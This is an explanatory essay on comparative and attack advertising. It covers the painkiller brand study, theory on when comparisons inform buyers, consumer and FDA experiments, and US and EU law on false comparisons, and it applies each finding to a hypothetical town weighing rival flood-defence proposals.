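The researchers also had to infer how much an attack promotes the attacker's own brand. They found that brands spent about 60 cents less on self-promotion for each extra dollar they spent on attacks, and concluded that a dollar of attacks promotes a brand about as much as 60 cents of self-promotion. The published version, *Push-me pull-you* (Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2016), describes attacks as about half as powerful as self-promotion. Advertising and market share affect each other, so the researchers used the prices of unbranded painkillers to help separate cause from effect. This wouldn't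 rule out the simpler explanation that a marketing department with a fixed budget has less left for self-promotion after paying for attacks.

### Who lost and who gained

By these estimates, each extra dollar Advil spent attacking Tylenol reduced Tylenol's profit by about $1.91, with a plausible range of $1.33 to $2.35. An extra dollar spent praising Advil would have reduced it by only about 5 cents.

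The results for other pairs of brands were very different. Each dollar Tylenol spent attacking Bayer cost Bayer $1.31, and each dollar it spent attacking Aleve cost Aleve $3.60. The estimate for Tylenol's attacks on Advil was $7.47, but the plausible range ran from $3.69 to $14.63. The range is wide because the calculation divides by the diversion ratio, the share of Tylenol's lost customers who go to Advil. That share seemed to be very small, so a small error in it produces a large error in the estimate.

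Even the figure for Advil's attacks on Tylenol is less certain than its range suggests. The main estimates in the 2015 paper are a push of 0.66 and a diversion ratio of 0.153 from Advil to Tylenol. With these and the two brands' market shares, the formula gives about $2.80 instead of $1.91. The supplement to an earlier draft has estimates from $1.91 to $3.40, depending on the statistical method. "About $2" is therefore a rough figure, though Tylenol loses more than a dollar in every version.

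Rivals that an attack did not target usually profited from it. When Aleve spent another dollar attacking Tylenol, Advil's profit rose by 33 cents, because some of Tylenol's lost customers went to Advil. The attack also improved Aleve's image, which took some business from Advil, but less than Advil gained from Tylenol. When Advil spent another dollar attacking Aleve, Motrin's profit rose by 48 cents and Tylenol's by 37 cents. Two of the eight effects on untargeted rivals that the researchers could estimate were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

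Bystanders also gained in the Italian elections, but there the attacker tended to lose support. A backlash against the painkiller brands would appear in the model as a negative push, but the estimated push is clearly positive. One likely reason for the difference is that a comparative ad also tells buyers what is good about the sponsor, whereas Landi's attack video in Castelgufo offered voters nothing.

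When Aleve spends an extra dollar on advertising against Tylenol, Tylenol loses $2.11 and Advil gains 33 cents. Aleve only earns back the dollar it spent, so the three brands together are $1.78 worse off.

### A simulated ban

Anderson and colleagues then simulated a ban on attacks. They built a simplified market from their estimates and cut spending on attacks to zero in steps of 10 percent. At each step they calculated the prices the six brands would charge and their spending on self-promotion.

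Total advertising fell for every brand except Excedrin, and all six made more profit. Prices and sales hardly changed. Tylenol's advertising fell by over $2 million a month, partly because it had fewer attacks to answer, and its profit rose by nearly $2 million a month. Advil and Aleve shifted some of their spending on attacks to ads praising their own products. Advil still saved nearly $2 million a month on advertising, but its profit rose by about a quarter of that at most.

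These gains are smaller than the $2 of harm per dollar of attack might suggest, because that figure describes what happens when one brand spends slightly more and its rivals change nothing. A ban improves the image of all the targets at once, so most of the effects on sales cancel out and the brands gain mainly the money they no longer spend. The researchers compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each brand does better by attacking but all would do better if none did.

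The simulation needed a diversion ratio for each of the 30 possible pairings of attacker and target, but the researchers could estimate only 12 from the spending data. They therefore used averages of the highest values consistent with the brands' spending. They also assumed that sales change linearly with each brand's perceived quality minus its price. That is a reasonable approximation for small changes, but banning attacks would be a large change for Aleve, which spent three quarters of its advertising money on them.

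The larger problem is that the simulation includes the six brands' profits but not the welfare of the people who take the pills. Stable market shares don't show that a ban would leave buyers unaffected. If one person switches from Tylenol to Aleve and another switches from Aleve to Tylenol, both brands keep their shares, but each person may end up with a painkiller that suits them better or worse.

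The industry's reason for a ban hardly applies to the flood plans. A page of comments from an AI system costs almost nothing to produce, so a ban would save little besides the engineer's reading time. The town also has no reason to protect the proposers' success rates. A loss like Tylenol's $2 should matter to the town only if buyers left for a bad reason.

### Whether the attacks were informative

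Anderson and colleagues didn't test whether the attacks were true. An Australian court examined the evidence for a different painkiller campaign, which claimed that Nurofen worked faster and better on headaches than Panadol. Stiel (2018) reports in *Nurofen maker in need of fast pain relief* that the court ruled the campaign misleading, although the claims had some support.

In a companion study of the American ads, *Information Content of Advertising*, Anderson, Ciliberto and Liaukonyte (2012) measured the information in each ad by counting its product claims, such as "fast", "strong" or "gentle on the stomach". Comparative ads made more claims than ads that only praised their own brand, even after the researchers accounted for the brands' sizes and medical qualities. Aleve, which relied most on comparison, averaged 3.8 claims per ad, compared with 2.5 for Tylenol.

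Geer found much the same in presidential ads, but counting claims can't show whether they are true or useful.

The companion study also collected medical evidence on the drugs, which allows a rough check on what an attacker could honestly say. Lower numbers are better in every column of the table below. The first column shows how many people must take the drug for one of them to get relief they wouldn't otherwise have had.

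| Brand | People treated for each one helped | Rank for speed | Relative risk to stomach and gut | Relative risk to heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advil | 2.4 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.44 |
| Aleve | 2.3 | 3 | 9.1 | 1.44 |
| Bayer | 4.0 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.07 |
| Tylenol | 3.8 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.35 |

Advil has claimed to be faster and stronger than Tylenol, and these figures support it. Aleve could truthfully claim to be stronger than Tylenol too. But a buyer with a weak stomach would most need to know that Aleve's stomach risk is about nine times Tylenol's. Tylenol's maker had every reason to point this out and could afford the airtime. Comparative advertising serves buyers best when the rival can reply and buyers hear both sides.

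Competitors can't advertise a risk that nobody has found. At the end of 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that people taking Aleve's active ingredient in a clinical study appeared to have a higher risk of heart attack or stroke. By the end of January, Aleve's sales had fallen by more than half. Its market share recovered within months, but no brand suffered a comparable loss in nearly five years of constant attack advertising. For the flood plans, an independent test of B's wall might matter more than anything A and C write about it.

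### When comparison helps buyers

The push and the pull change what buyers think of a brand, but the model does not specify whether their new opinion is more accurate. In *Comparative Advertising*, Anderson and Renault (2006) instead assumed that every claim is true and that buyers draw the right conclusions, so an attack can only inform. They asked when a firm would reveal something about a rival that the rival would prefer to hide.

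A product's *quality*, on which all buyers agree, is different from its *match*, which is how well it suits a particular buyer. Subway, for example, advertised its sandwiches as healthier than McDonald's food. That claim attracts people who worry about their health, but someone who wants a filling lunch may take it as a warning. Quiznos, a rival chain, attacked Subway on that point.

When two firms sell products of similar quality, each willingly reveals how well its own product suits buyers. Buyers will pay more for a product they know suits them, so both firms can raise their prices. Comparative advertising adds no information in this case, because buyers already know how well each product suits them.

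Comparing both products matters when one firm is much stronger. Suppose that buyers value brand S at $10 on average and brand W at $4, and that both cost nothing to make. How well each brand suits a particular buyer adds or subtracts up to $1, with every value equally likely. If buyers don't know how well either brand suits them, S can charge $6 and still sell to everyone, even if W gives its product away. W can't win any customers by describing only its own product, because S would keep them all by lowering its price to $5. But if W reveals how well both products suit each buyer, a few buyers will discover that W suits them unusually well and S unusually badly. S lets those few go, because keeping them would require cutting the price for everybody.

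The table shows the results of putting these invented numbers into Anderson and Renault's formulas. The last four rows are averages per buyer in the market.

| | Comparison banned | Comparison allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Price of S | $6.00 | $5.10 |
| Price of W | $0.00 | $0.37 |
| Share of buyers choosing W | 0% | 7% |
| Benefit to buyers | $4.00 | $4.92 |
| Profit of S | $6.00 | $4.76 |
| Profit of W | $0.00 | $0.02 |
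| Total | $10.00 | $9.70 |

Buyers gain 92 cents each from W's attack, but S loses more than that, so the total falls. This happens because 7 percent of buyers now choose W, the worse product. Even the buyer who likes W most and S least would prefer S at the same price, but W is now so much cheaper that it is the better bargain.

Buyers don't always gain from these attacks. In one of Anderson and Renault's examples, the weaker firm starts to attack when the gap in quality is about 3.7 times the typical strength of a buyer's personal taste. Until the gap reaches about 5.8 times, the attacks leave buyers worse off, because prices rise by more than the better matches are worth. Buyers gain when the gap is larger than that.

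In this theory, buyers can gain even when the target loses, so the $2 figure for Tylenol can't show whether the attacks did any good. Anderson and colleagues accept this. They write that their results might not apply to other industries, that comparison may be valuable where new products compete with established ones, and that future work should consider how comparisons inform buyers.

The painkiller data only partly fit the theory. Weaker brands mostly attacked the leader, as predicted. But Tylenol, which should have had no reason to attack, spent $78 million on attacks, and the smallest brands attacked less than Advil and Aleve did. Anderson and Renault suggest that some advertising persuades without informing, which could explain Tylenol's attacks. Their proofs cover only two firms, but they suspect that with several firms, those in the middle may attack most because the weakest have little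 to gain.

The theory would also work differently for flood plans, because proposers don't set a price and keep the profit. An attack couldn't force system A to offer the town a discount, and discounts were the main way buyers gained in the example. A low price also couldn't tempt the engineer into choosing a worse plan. The remaining benefit is a better match between the plan and the town. Pumping stations may be the best choice for most towns, and A has no incentive to say more than that, but system C has an incentive to point out that this town's power fails in every big storm.

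## How consumers read comparative claims

Anderson and Renault's theory assumes that buyers draw the right conclusions from true comparisons. To find out what real people conclude, marketing researchers usually show one group an ad that compares the sponsor's product with a competitor's, and another group an ordinary ad for the same product. Early experiments had conflicting results, so *Comparative versus noncomparative advertising* (Grewal and Kavanoor, 1997) combined them in a meta-analysis.

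Comparative ads attracted more attention than non-comparative ads, and people became more aware of the brand and thought more about the message. People also liked the sponsor's brand more, were more inclined to buy it, and bought more of it. But they found the source of the claims less believable and liked the ads themselves less.

### How a less believable ad can sell more

A comparative ad can be less credible than an ordinary one and still win over more people if enough extra people take in its claim. Suppose 100 people see an ordinary soup ad, 20 take in its claim, and 60 percent of those 20 believe it, which makes 12 believers. If 40 of the 100 take in a comparative version and only 45 percent of those 40 believe it, there are 18 believers.

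Consumers may also discount a claim without rejecting it. If an ad claims that a soup contains twice as many vegetables as its rival, a shopper who believes only half of the difference still thinks it contains 50 percent more. People can also dislike an ad and still buy the soup. Landi was both the advertiser and the product, so it was harder for voters to dislike the attack video and still vote for Landi.

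Extra attention is worth much less in a contest between proposers, because the town's engineer has to read every comment anyway. Pechmann and Stewart (1990), in *The effects of comparative advertising on attention, memory, and purchase intentions*, asked why marketers believed in comparative ads when academics kept finding no effect. They pointed out that most experiments had inflated people's attention to the comparative claims, which could have hidden the ads' main advantage. The engineer is in the same position as the people in those experiments. If all 100 people in the soup example had to read the ad, 60 would believe the ordinary version and 45 would believe the comparative one.

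Naming the competitor may still make people think harder about an ad. In an experiment reported in *Comparative advertising: citing or not the leading brand and its price*, two groups watched 20-second ads for a well-known challenger brand. One version gave the leading brand's name and price, and the other referred to "brand X" and gave no price. The first version made people more willing to buy, because they were more likely to process the message and then found it more compelling. But the versions differed in both name and price, so the price may explain most of the effect.

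### Which brands gain from comparison

Grewal and Kavanoor found that new brands seemed to gain most when they compared themselves with established ones. One likely reason is that naming a famous rival helps people understand what an unfamiliar product is for, whereas a market leader that names a newcomer gives it free publicity. The results also varied with the message's content and whether the ad did anything to make its claims more credible.

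The results also depended on what researchers asked. Suppose a shopper rates two soups 7 out of 10, and an ad then lowers the rival's rating to 6 without changing the sponsor's. A researcher who asks only about the sponsor's soup will find no effect, but one who asks how the soups compare will find a gain of one point. The engineer has to choose between plans, so the relevant measure is how they compare.

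*Modelling consumer response to differing levels of comparative advertising* (del Barrio‐García and Luque‐Martínez, 2003) tested ads of differing comparative intensity on 720 consumers in four areas of Spain. The more intense the comparison, the less people believed it and the more counter-arguments they thought of, which made them like and want the brand less. Lesser-known brands still benefited most from comparison, which increased attention and strengthened intentions to buy.

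Counter-arguments make an ad less persuasive, but they may help someone judging rival plans. An engineer who reads A's claim that C's wetland will breed mosquitoes, and asks how A could know that, is doing the job properly. The benefit depends on whether people think of more objections to false comparisons than to true ones. The Spanish experiment doesn't show whether they do, because it measured only how well ads persuaded people.

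*Comparative advertising effectiveness in Latin America* reports an experiment in Chile that varied the intensity of the comparison, how involving the product was, and whether the sponsor was the market leader. Comparative ads did no better than ordinary ones, whether or not the sponsor was the market leader. The researchers suspected that Chileans disbelieved the ads partly because such advertising was new to them. If so, an engineer's reaction to the first few contests between proposers may be a poor guide to how they will react to later ones.

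*Using strengths to attack weaknesses* reports a large benefit from comparing environmentally friendly products with conventional ones. People who saw the comparison rated their intention to buy 5.88 on average, against 5.33 for those who saw an ordinary ad, an effect size of 0.85. Only 60 people took part, and small studies of political attacks also tended to produce the largest effects. Participants who saw the comparison also rated the information as more useful for judging the product, but that doesn't show that they judged it more accurately.

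### Claims that readers can check

Consumers seem most suspicious of comparisons they can't verify. *Comparative Versus Noncomparative Advertising* (2000), which came after the similarly titled meta-analysis, distinguishes *search attributes*, which buyers can check before they pay (such as a soup's salt content), from *experience attributes*, which they discover only by using the product (such as the soup's taste). Its experiments suggest that comparative ads may be less believable than ordinary ads when the claims are about experience attributes, and about equally believable when they are about search attributes.

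The article tests an explanation based on how people interpret an advertiser's motives. If the claim is about salt content, which a shopper can check, the advertiser has an obvious reason to be accurate. If the claim is about taste, the shopper may decide the advertiser is criticising the rival just to sell more soup.

Most services, such as haircuts, are experience products, meaning that buyers can't test them in advance. WARC, a marketing research publisher, describes a study by Beard, a professor at the University of Oklahoma, in which people found a service brand's comparative ad hard to believe. Beard advised prominent brands to be wary of comparison, especially when advertising to older people.

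Suspicion of uncheckable claims is sensible, but it weakens true warnings as well as false ones. The engineer can check the comment about the flooded village, so it should lose little credibility for coming from a rival. A warning about A's future maintenance bills would lose much more, even if it were true.

### The same fact with different wording

A comparison can present the same facts as praise for the sponsor or as criticism of the rival. System A could write that its pumps fail less often than B's wall, or that B's wall fails more often than A's pumps. Jain, Lindsey and colleagues (2007) studied this choice in three experiments in *For Better or For Worse*, distinguishing people focused on avoiding losses from people focused on making gains.

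The critical wording raised opinions of the advertised brand and lowered opinions of the competitor among people trying to avoid losses, who also evaluated the competitor first. Among people pursuing gains, the positive wording raised opinions of the advertised brand more than the critical wording did, and opinions of the competitor did not depend on the wording.

An engineer choosing a flood defence probably thinks mainly about what could go wrong, so the critical wording may do B more harm even though it adds no information. The town could avoid this by requiring every proposer to use the same form for comparisons, such as a table with one failure rate for each plan.

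### How a true comparison misleads

Barone and Miniard looked at ads that compare a product with a competitor on one point and describe its other features without comparison. Suppose an ad says that a phone's battery lasts longer than a rival's and that the phone has a sharp camera. A reader may conclude that the camera is also sharper than the rival's, which can be false even if both statements in the ad are true.

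Barone and Miniard (1999), in *How and when factual ad claims mislead consumers*, call this a "copy × copy interaction", because one part of the ad's text, or copy, changes how people understand another part. They tested how it happens and when it is most likely. System A could mislead the engineer in the same way by writing that its pumps take up less land than B's wall and will last for decades. The engineer may conclude that the pumps will outlast the wall, although A never compared their lifetimes.

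Advertisers pick the features on which they win, so consumers can't generalise from an advertised feature as they reasonably could from one picked at random. Suppose two phones differ on five features, and each phone has an even chance of being better on any one of them. A phone then has a 97 percent chance of winning on at least one feature, so its maker can nearly always find a true comparison to advertise. If the maker picks one of the phone's wins at random, the phone will be better on only about 40 percent of the remaining features on average, compared with the 50 percent a reader should have expected before seeing the ad.

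In real products, the quality of different features may be correlated, because a company that makes good batteries may also make good cameras. A product that wins on one feature would then be more likely to do well on the others than this calculation suggests. But the reader still has to allow for the maker having chosen which features to compare.

### Comparisons that readers finish for themselves

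Advertisers can also imply a comparison that they never make. "Nothing works faster" is true of every painkiller if they all work equally fast, but consumers can easily read it as a claim to be the fastest. "Works better" omits what the product is being compared with, which could be a competitor, last year's version, or no treatment at all.

Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found that people who were highly involved in reading an ad were likely to fill in an unfinished comparison wrongly as they read. Less involved people might do so only when a researcher questioned them, which made it look as if the ad had deceived them. Some surveys may therefore create the false beliefs they are supposed to measure.

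Careful reading did help when an ad included an inconspicuous qualification. Only the less involved readers missed it and were deceived. The engineer's close attention should therefore offer some protection against small print, but it may offer none against a comment such as "pumps perform better in a storm surge". The town could reject comparisons that don't name both sides.

A claim to be popular compares a product with all its competitors at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates prescription drug advertising, tested the phrase "#1 Prescribed" in print ads. According to the FDA's *Completed Research Projects*, the phrase changed how people saw the drug's benefits and what they believed doctors thought of it. Including figures for the drug's effectiveness did not greatly affect these perceptions. When people had to choose between drugs, one without the phrase needed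 to be at least 1.23 percent more effective for them to choose it.

That isn't necessarily a mistake. Doctors may prescribe a drug often because it works well, but they may also do so because it's cheap or has been around longer. If system A wrote that most towns choose pumping stations, the engineer would need to know whether those towns had similar rivers.

### Whether people notice what is missing

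People who understood selective comparison would be suspicious of whatever an advertiser left out. Voters in Polborn and Yi's model are suspicious in this way, which forces candidates to reveal more. Research on shop prices offers a test of whether real people react the same way.

When a shop compares some of its prices with a competitor's, those products can seem cheap, but people may also wonder why it hasn't compared the rest. Barone and colleagues, including Miniard, found both effects in an earlier study of "partially comparative pricing". *Reassessing retailers' usage of partially comparative pricing* (Mustapha Mohammed and Miniard, 2013) reports four studies that repeated the test. The comparisons again made the compared products seem cheaper, but people didn't think worse of the other prices unless the researchers had deliberately made them suspicious.

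The failed replication doesn't undermine the 1999 research on ads, because Barone and Miniard studied false beliefs that favour the advertiser, while the pricing studies looked for suspicion that would harm the shop. If anything, the replication makes selective comparison more worrying, because an advertiser seems to risk little by leaving out the comparisons it would lose.

However, all the participants were university students, and the uncompared products came from categories in which the shop made no comparisons. Shoppers might be more suspicious if a shop compared the prices of three soups and left out the fourth. The engineer is better placed than those shoppers to notice an omission, because the town can list the questions that matter and leave a visible blank wherever a proposer has made no comparison. The replication suggests that people can draw conclusions from a missing comparison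 once something prompts them to be suspicious.

### Comparisons in prescription drug ads

Patients usually can't compare two drugs by trying them side by side, and they can be injured if they misunderstand a drug's risks. The FDA ran two experiments on comparative claims, using ads for invented drugs. In one, 1,934 people with osteoarthritis saw a print or video ad that either made no comparison or claimed the drug was more effective than a named or unnamed competitor.

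Print ads that named the competitor made people think the drug was more effective and less risky than other versions of the ad did. Video ads had no such effect. Gaffney (2014), in *Comparative Claims in Advertising Make Drugs Seem Safer, More Effective*, reports average ratings on a seven-point scale. People who saw comparative claims rated the drug's effectiveness at 5.64, compared with 4.92 among those who didn't, and its danger at 3.98, compared with 4.90.

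The ad claimed that the drug relieved pain better, so it isn't surprising that people thought it more effective. They had much less reason to think it safer, because a stronger painkiller can easily be more dangerous, as Aleve's stomach risk shows. This looks like the kind of overgeneralisation that Barone and Miniard described, in which a claim about one feature improves people's opinion of another.

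The other experiment involved 5,317 people with high cholesterol or a high body mass index. Its ads compared what the drugs were approved to treat, how often patients took them, or how they worked in the body. None of these comparisons concerned effectiveness. A weekly pill, for example, may be more convenient than a daily one without working any better. But both print and video ads that named a competitor made the advertised drug seem more effective.

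The results for risk were less consistent. In the cholesterol experiment, naming the competitor in a print ad made the drug seem riskier than leaving it unnamed did, the opposite of the osteoarthritis result. Gaffney is therefore wrong that comparison made drugs seem safer and more effective across all groups. The FDA also found that illustrating the comparison in a video made people remember fewer of the drug's risks, perhaps because they were looking at the picture when the ad listed the risks.

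### Whether added information corrects the mistake

A regulator could let advertisers make partial comparisons if they add a warning about what the comparison leaves out. *Conveying Uncertainty About Price Savings and Risk and Efficacy in Comparative Advertising* (Boudewyns, Aikin and colleagues, 2016) tested such a warning on 1,490 people with diabetes. The ad compared the price of an invented drug, Veridan, with that of a real one, Lyrica. For some participants, it added that the two drugs might not be equally safe or effective and that actual savings might differ.

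The warning in the ad comparing drug prices was in the top half, just below the price claim, and an asterisk linked the two. Still, 59 percent of the people shown the warning failed to report it accurately. Those who noticed it were more likely to agree that the ad conveyed uncertainty about how the drugs compared. They also rated the price comparison about 0.29 standard deviations less accurate than people who saw no warning did.

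If the warning had no effect on everyone else, its average effect on beliefs about price would be only about 0.12. Even that may be too high, because people who notice warnings are probably more careful readers and might have doubted the price comparison anyway.

Expertise didn't solve the problem in a similar test of 1,438 doctors, reported in *Physician response to contextualized price-comparison claims in prescription drug advertising* (Betts, Aikin and colleagues, 2017). About 76 percent recognised the price claim afterwards, but only 45 percent recognised the warning. The warning didn't make the doctors any less certain that the drugs were interchangeable. The price comparison may also have led them to think the drug's risks were less severe, although a low price is no evidence of safety.

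The town's engineer is an expert too, so these results are a reason not to rely on a general disclaimer at the foot of each comment. Specific figures may work better. In other experiments, the FDA found that people overestimated a drug's benefits when pictures exaggerated them. Adding numbers helped people remember how well the drug worked and, in some cases, gave them a more accurate impression despite the pictures.

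A later correction can also help. The FDA showed people a misleading television drug ad and then one that corrected it. The correction reduced false beliefs about how well the drug worked, but helped less when the original ad had left out a risk. If engineers respond similarly, system B's reply could undo an exaggeration about A's pumps more easily than it could draw attention to a weakness that A never mentioned. The delay before the correction made little difference, so B's reply might still help if it arrived after the engineer had read A's comments.

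## Legal rules on false comparisons between products

A correction can undo some of the harm from a misleading comparison, but somebody first has to decide that the comparison was misleading. For most products, courts, regulators and industry bodies decide this, usually after the criticised rival complains. Their rules differ mainly in what each side has to prove.

### Why American regulators favour comparison

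By the late 1970s many American trade associations and broadcasters had codes against "disparagement" or "unfairly attacking" competitors. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, told them in its *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* (1979) not to restrain truthful comparisons and warned that it could challenge codes that did. It argued that such comparisons help people choose, encourage firms to improve their products, and can lower prices.

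The Commission had taken the same view in 1963, in a case against Carter Products. A hearing examiner wanted to forbid Carter from disparaging competing products by using false pictures or demonstrations "or otherwise". The Commission deleted the last two words because they would have stopped Carter from truthfully telling buyers what its product could do and a competitor's could not. A town that banned all disparagement would likewise block truthful criticism of rival plans.

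Under the 1979 policy, industry bodies were also not to demand stronger evidence for comparisons than for other claims. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for a claim when they make it, according to the guide *Comparative Advertising Law in the US*. Barigozzi and Peitz, in *Comparative Advertising and Competition Policy*, doubt that the law treats comparisons and other claims equally in practice, because competitors can take action against a comparison much more easily than against a firm's praise of itself.

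### What a rival has to prove

Since 1974, firms that object to a competitor's ad have often sued under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a 1946 trademark law, instead of going to the Commission. A court can order the competitor to stop the ad, run corrective advertising and pay damages.

In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000), Judge E. Grady Jolly listed five things, all of which a plaintiff must show to win. The ad must contain a false or misleading statement of fact about a product. The statement must have deceived, or been capable of deceiving, a substantial share of likely buyers. The deception must be *material*, meaning likely to influence what people buy. The product must be in interstate commerce, and the plaintiff must have suffered harm or be likely to suffer it.

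Puffery fails the first requirement because it isn't a statement of fact. Jolly describes two forms: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and a claim of superiority so vague that it is only an opinion.

Factual claims can be literally false or merely misleading. When an ad is literally false, the court presumes that it deceived people. Beebe's trademark law casebook (2019) gives the example of Clorox ads that misrepresented how fast a competitor's resealable plastic bags leaked. When an ad is true but misleading, the plaintiff has to prove the deception, usually with a consumer survey. *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a guide by the law firm Venable, gives the example of a food advertised as "cholesterol free" that raises the cholesterol of people who eat it.

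Occasionally a true statement has only one meaning in context, and that meaning is false. Venable gives the example of an ad saying that no restaurant chef in New York uses a certain brand of mixer. The ad implies that the chefs rejected the brand. If the brand doesn't make a professional mixer, that implication is false, and a competitor could win without a survey.

It also matters whether the advertiser claims to have evidence. The table applies the American rules to invented comments from system A.

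| System A's comment | What system B would have to prove |
|---|---|
| "Pumps are simply the better choice." | Nothing would help, because this is puffery |
| "Our pumps fail less often than B's wall." | The pumps do not fail less often |
| "Tests show that our pumps fail less often than B's wall." | The tests do not support this conclusion |
| "B's wall failed twice in trials." (A's pumps failed five times.) | Readers took this to mean that pumps are more reliable, and it was likely to affect their choice |

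If nobody has ever compared the two failure rates, B can easily defeat the claim about tests but not the plain claim, which it has no way to prove false. A rival's lawsuit is therefore a bigger threat to advertisers who cite evidence than to those who just assert something. The Commission's rule that advertisers must have evidence beforehand also covers plain claims, but only when the Commission chooses to act.

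The burden of proof also depends on the remedy. A plaintiff seeking damages for a misleading ad must show that it actually deceived buyers, while one seeking to stop the ad needs only some evidence that it tends to deceive them.

### Pizza Hut v. Papa John's

Papa John's had used the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." since 1995 and invested over $300 million in it. In 1997 Pizza Hut, the largest American pizza chain, dared anyone to find a better pizza, and Papa John's responded with ads attacking Pizza Hut. Some reported a taste test in which 58 percent of people preferred Papa John's traditional crust. Others contrasted Papa John's fresh tomatoes with its competitors' remanufactured tomato paste, or the filtered water in its dough with the tap water the "biggest chain" used. The slogan appeared at or near the end of each ingredient ad.

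Pizza Hut accepted that the facts about ingredients were true, but argued that they made no difference to the pizza. Its evidence showed that the two sauces had essentially the same water content by the time they went on the dough, and that using filtered rather than tap water made no measurable difference to the dough. After a trial of more than three weeks, a jury found the slogan and the ads about sauce and dough false or misleading, but not the taste-test ads. The trial judge barred Papa John's from describing its pizza or ingredients as "better" and awarded Pizza Hut about $468,000 for corrective advertising.

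The appeals court overturned the judgment. Jolly wrote that the slogan was puffery when it stood alone, because what makes one ingredient or pizza better than another is a matter of taste. But the comparisons gave the word "better" a definition. At the end of an ad about tomatoes and water, the slogan meant that fresh tomatoes and filtered water produce a better pizza, which is a factual claim. The jury had enough evidence to find this claim misleading.

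Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't proved that the misleading claim was likely to affect what people bought. The trial judge had excluded its survey about the slogan on pizza boxes. Its two other surveys were about the taste-test ads, which the jury hadn't found misleading. Papa John's own research found that 48 percent of people thought it had better ingredients than other national chains, but they might have formed that opinion by eating the pizza. Pizza Hut also argued that Papa John's executives had wanted to create this impression, but their intentions weren't evidence that anyone had relied on it.

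Sales figures wouldn't have shown whether the ingredient ads influenced what people bought. In May 1997 Papa John's sales were 11.7 percent higher than a year earlier while Pizza Hut's were 8 percent lower, but Papa John's was then running different ads, in which a co-founder of Pizza Hut praised its pizza. A better test would have been to show the ingredient ads to one group and neutral ads to another, then ask both which pizza they would buy. The jury never considered whether the ads influenced buyers, because the trial judge had refused Papa John's request to put that question to them. Pizza Hut's lawyer complained that the appeals court had invented a new definition of materiality, according to the trade publication Just Food, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

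Materiality is much easier to test for criticism of flood plans than for pizza advertising. The town can ask the engineer which comments affected the decision, although people don't always know what influenced them. If the judge is an AI model, the town can rerun the choice without the disputed comment.

### When the critic has nothing to sell

The Lanham Act applies to commercial advertising. Under common law, the rules judges have developed through earlier decisions, a firm can sue anyone who disparages its product, but it has more to prove. It generally has to show that the statement was false, that the critic knew this or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that the statement caused a specific financial loss. Under the Lanham Act, a competitor can lose even if it honestly believed its claim.

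The loudspeaker maker Bose sued Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, for product disparagement over a 1970 review. The review said the sound of instruments played through Bose speakers tended to wander "about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers, and that the reviewer had known this. In Bose v. Consumers Union (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against Bose because it decided the evidence showed a poor choice of words rather than a deliberate lie. The Court used a test designed to protect criticism of public officials, without deciding whether it should apply to every case about a product.

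American law is thus more lenient toward mistakes by an independent reviewer than by a competitor. That seems right for flood plans as well. Harsh penalties for honest mistakes could make a reviewer with no plan in the contest keep quiet about flaws it isn't sure of. A proposer gains from a false comment about a rival's plan even if it believes the comment, so the town has more reason to make proposers check their comments first.

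### An industry's own referee

American firms can also take a dispute to the National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs. Under its rules, published in *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (BBB National Programs, 2025), anyone can challenge the accuracy of a non-political national ad. The two sides exchange evidence in confidence, and the NAD then publishes a decision. There is a fast track for simple disputes and a slower one for cases with complicated scientific evidence. The NAD can only recommend changes. Advertisers may refuse to take part, but the NAD then refers them to a government agency.

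The NAD asks whether the advertiser's evidence supports its claim, so it can reject an untested claim that might survive in court. For example, after AT&T challenged T-Mobile's claim that customers could "save on every plan vs. the other big guys", the NAD recommended that T-Mobile drop it (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue "Save On Every Plan"*, 2025). T-Mobile's calculation had included the cost of streaming services, which people wouldn't expect in a comparison of phone plans.

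In October 2025 AT&T ran an ad in which the actor Luke Wilson held up a mock newspaper with the headline "T-Mobile Most Challenged for Deceptive Ads". AT&T added in a press release that the industry's watchdog, the National Advertising Division (NAD), had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years. The next day, the NAD demanded that AT&T withdraw both. BBB National Programs (2025) pointed out that participants agree not to use the NAD's decisions for promotion, and argued that a voluntary process depends on such agreements. Its concern is understandable, since firms may refuse to take part if a competitor can advertise every ruling against them.

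AT&T sued six days later. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argued that the ad didn't mention the NAD or any decision, that the rule covered only cases in which AT&T had taken part, and that the NAD itself had published all the information. It added that a court order against true statements would violate the company's right to free speech. AT&T also alleged that the NAD's accusations had led several television networks to pause the ad.

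In December, the NAD withdrew its demand "in all respects" and accepted that the ad relied on public information, according to The Desk's *BBB National Programs retracts challenge of AT&T ad spot* (2025). AT&T dropped the lawsuit the next day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025) reported. No court ruled on whether the NAD can enforce its ban on promotional use.

AT&T's headline could mislead even if it was true. MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile* quotes a T-Mobile spokesperson, who replied that AT&T had filed most of the complaints itself. Any firm can make a competitor the "most challenged" by challenging it often. The 16 adverse decisions are better evidence, but AT&T counted two claims twice in its list because two competitors had challenged each one separately. In several of the 16 cases, the NAD also upheld some of T-Mobile's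 other claims.

An engineer would benefit from knowing what share of each system's past comments turned out to be false. But the town should compile this record itself and report that share rather than the number of complaints, because system B could otherwise ruin A's record by complaining about everything A wrote.

### Europe's conditions for a lawful comparison

Several European countries used to ban comparative advertising completely. The European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) permits a comparison if it meets all of these conditions:

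- It is not misleading.
- It compares products that meet the same needs or have the same purpose.
- It objectively compares one or more features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative, such as price.
- It does not discredit or denigrate a competitor or its products, trade marks, activities or circumstances.
- If the product has a designation of origin, it compares it only with products that have the same designation.
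- It does not take unfair advantage of a competitor's reputation.
- It does not present the product as an imitation of one with a protected trade mark.
- It does not confuse the advertiser or its products with a competitor or the competitor's products.

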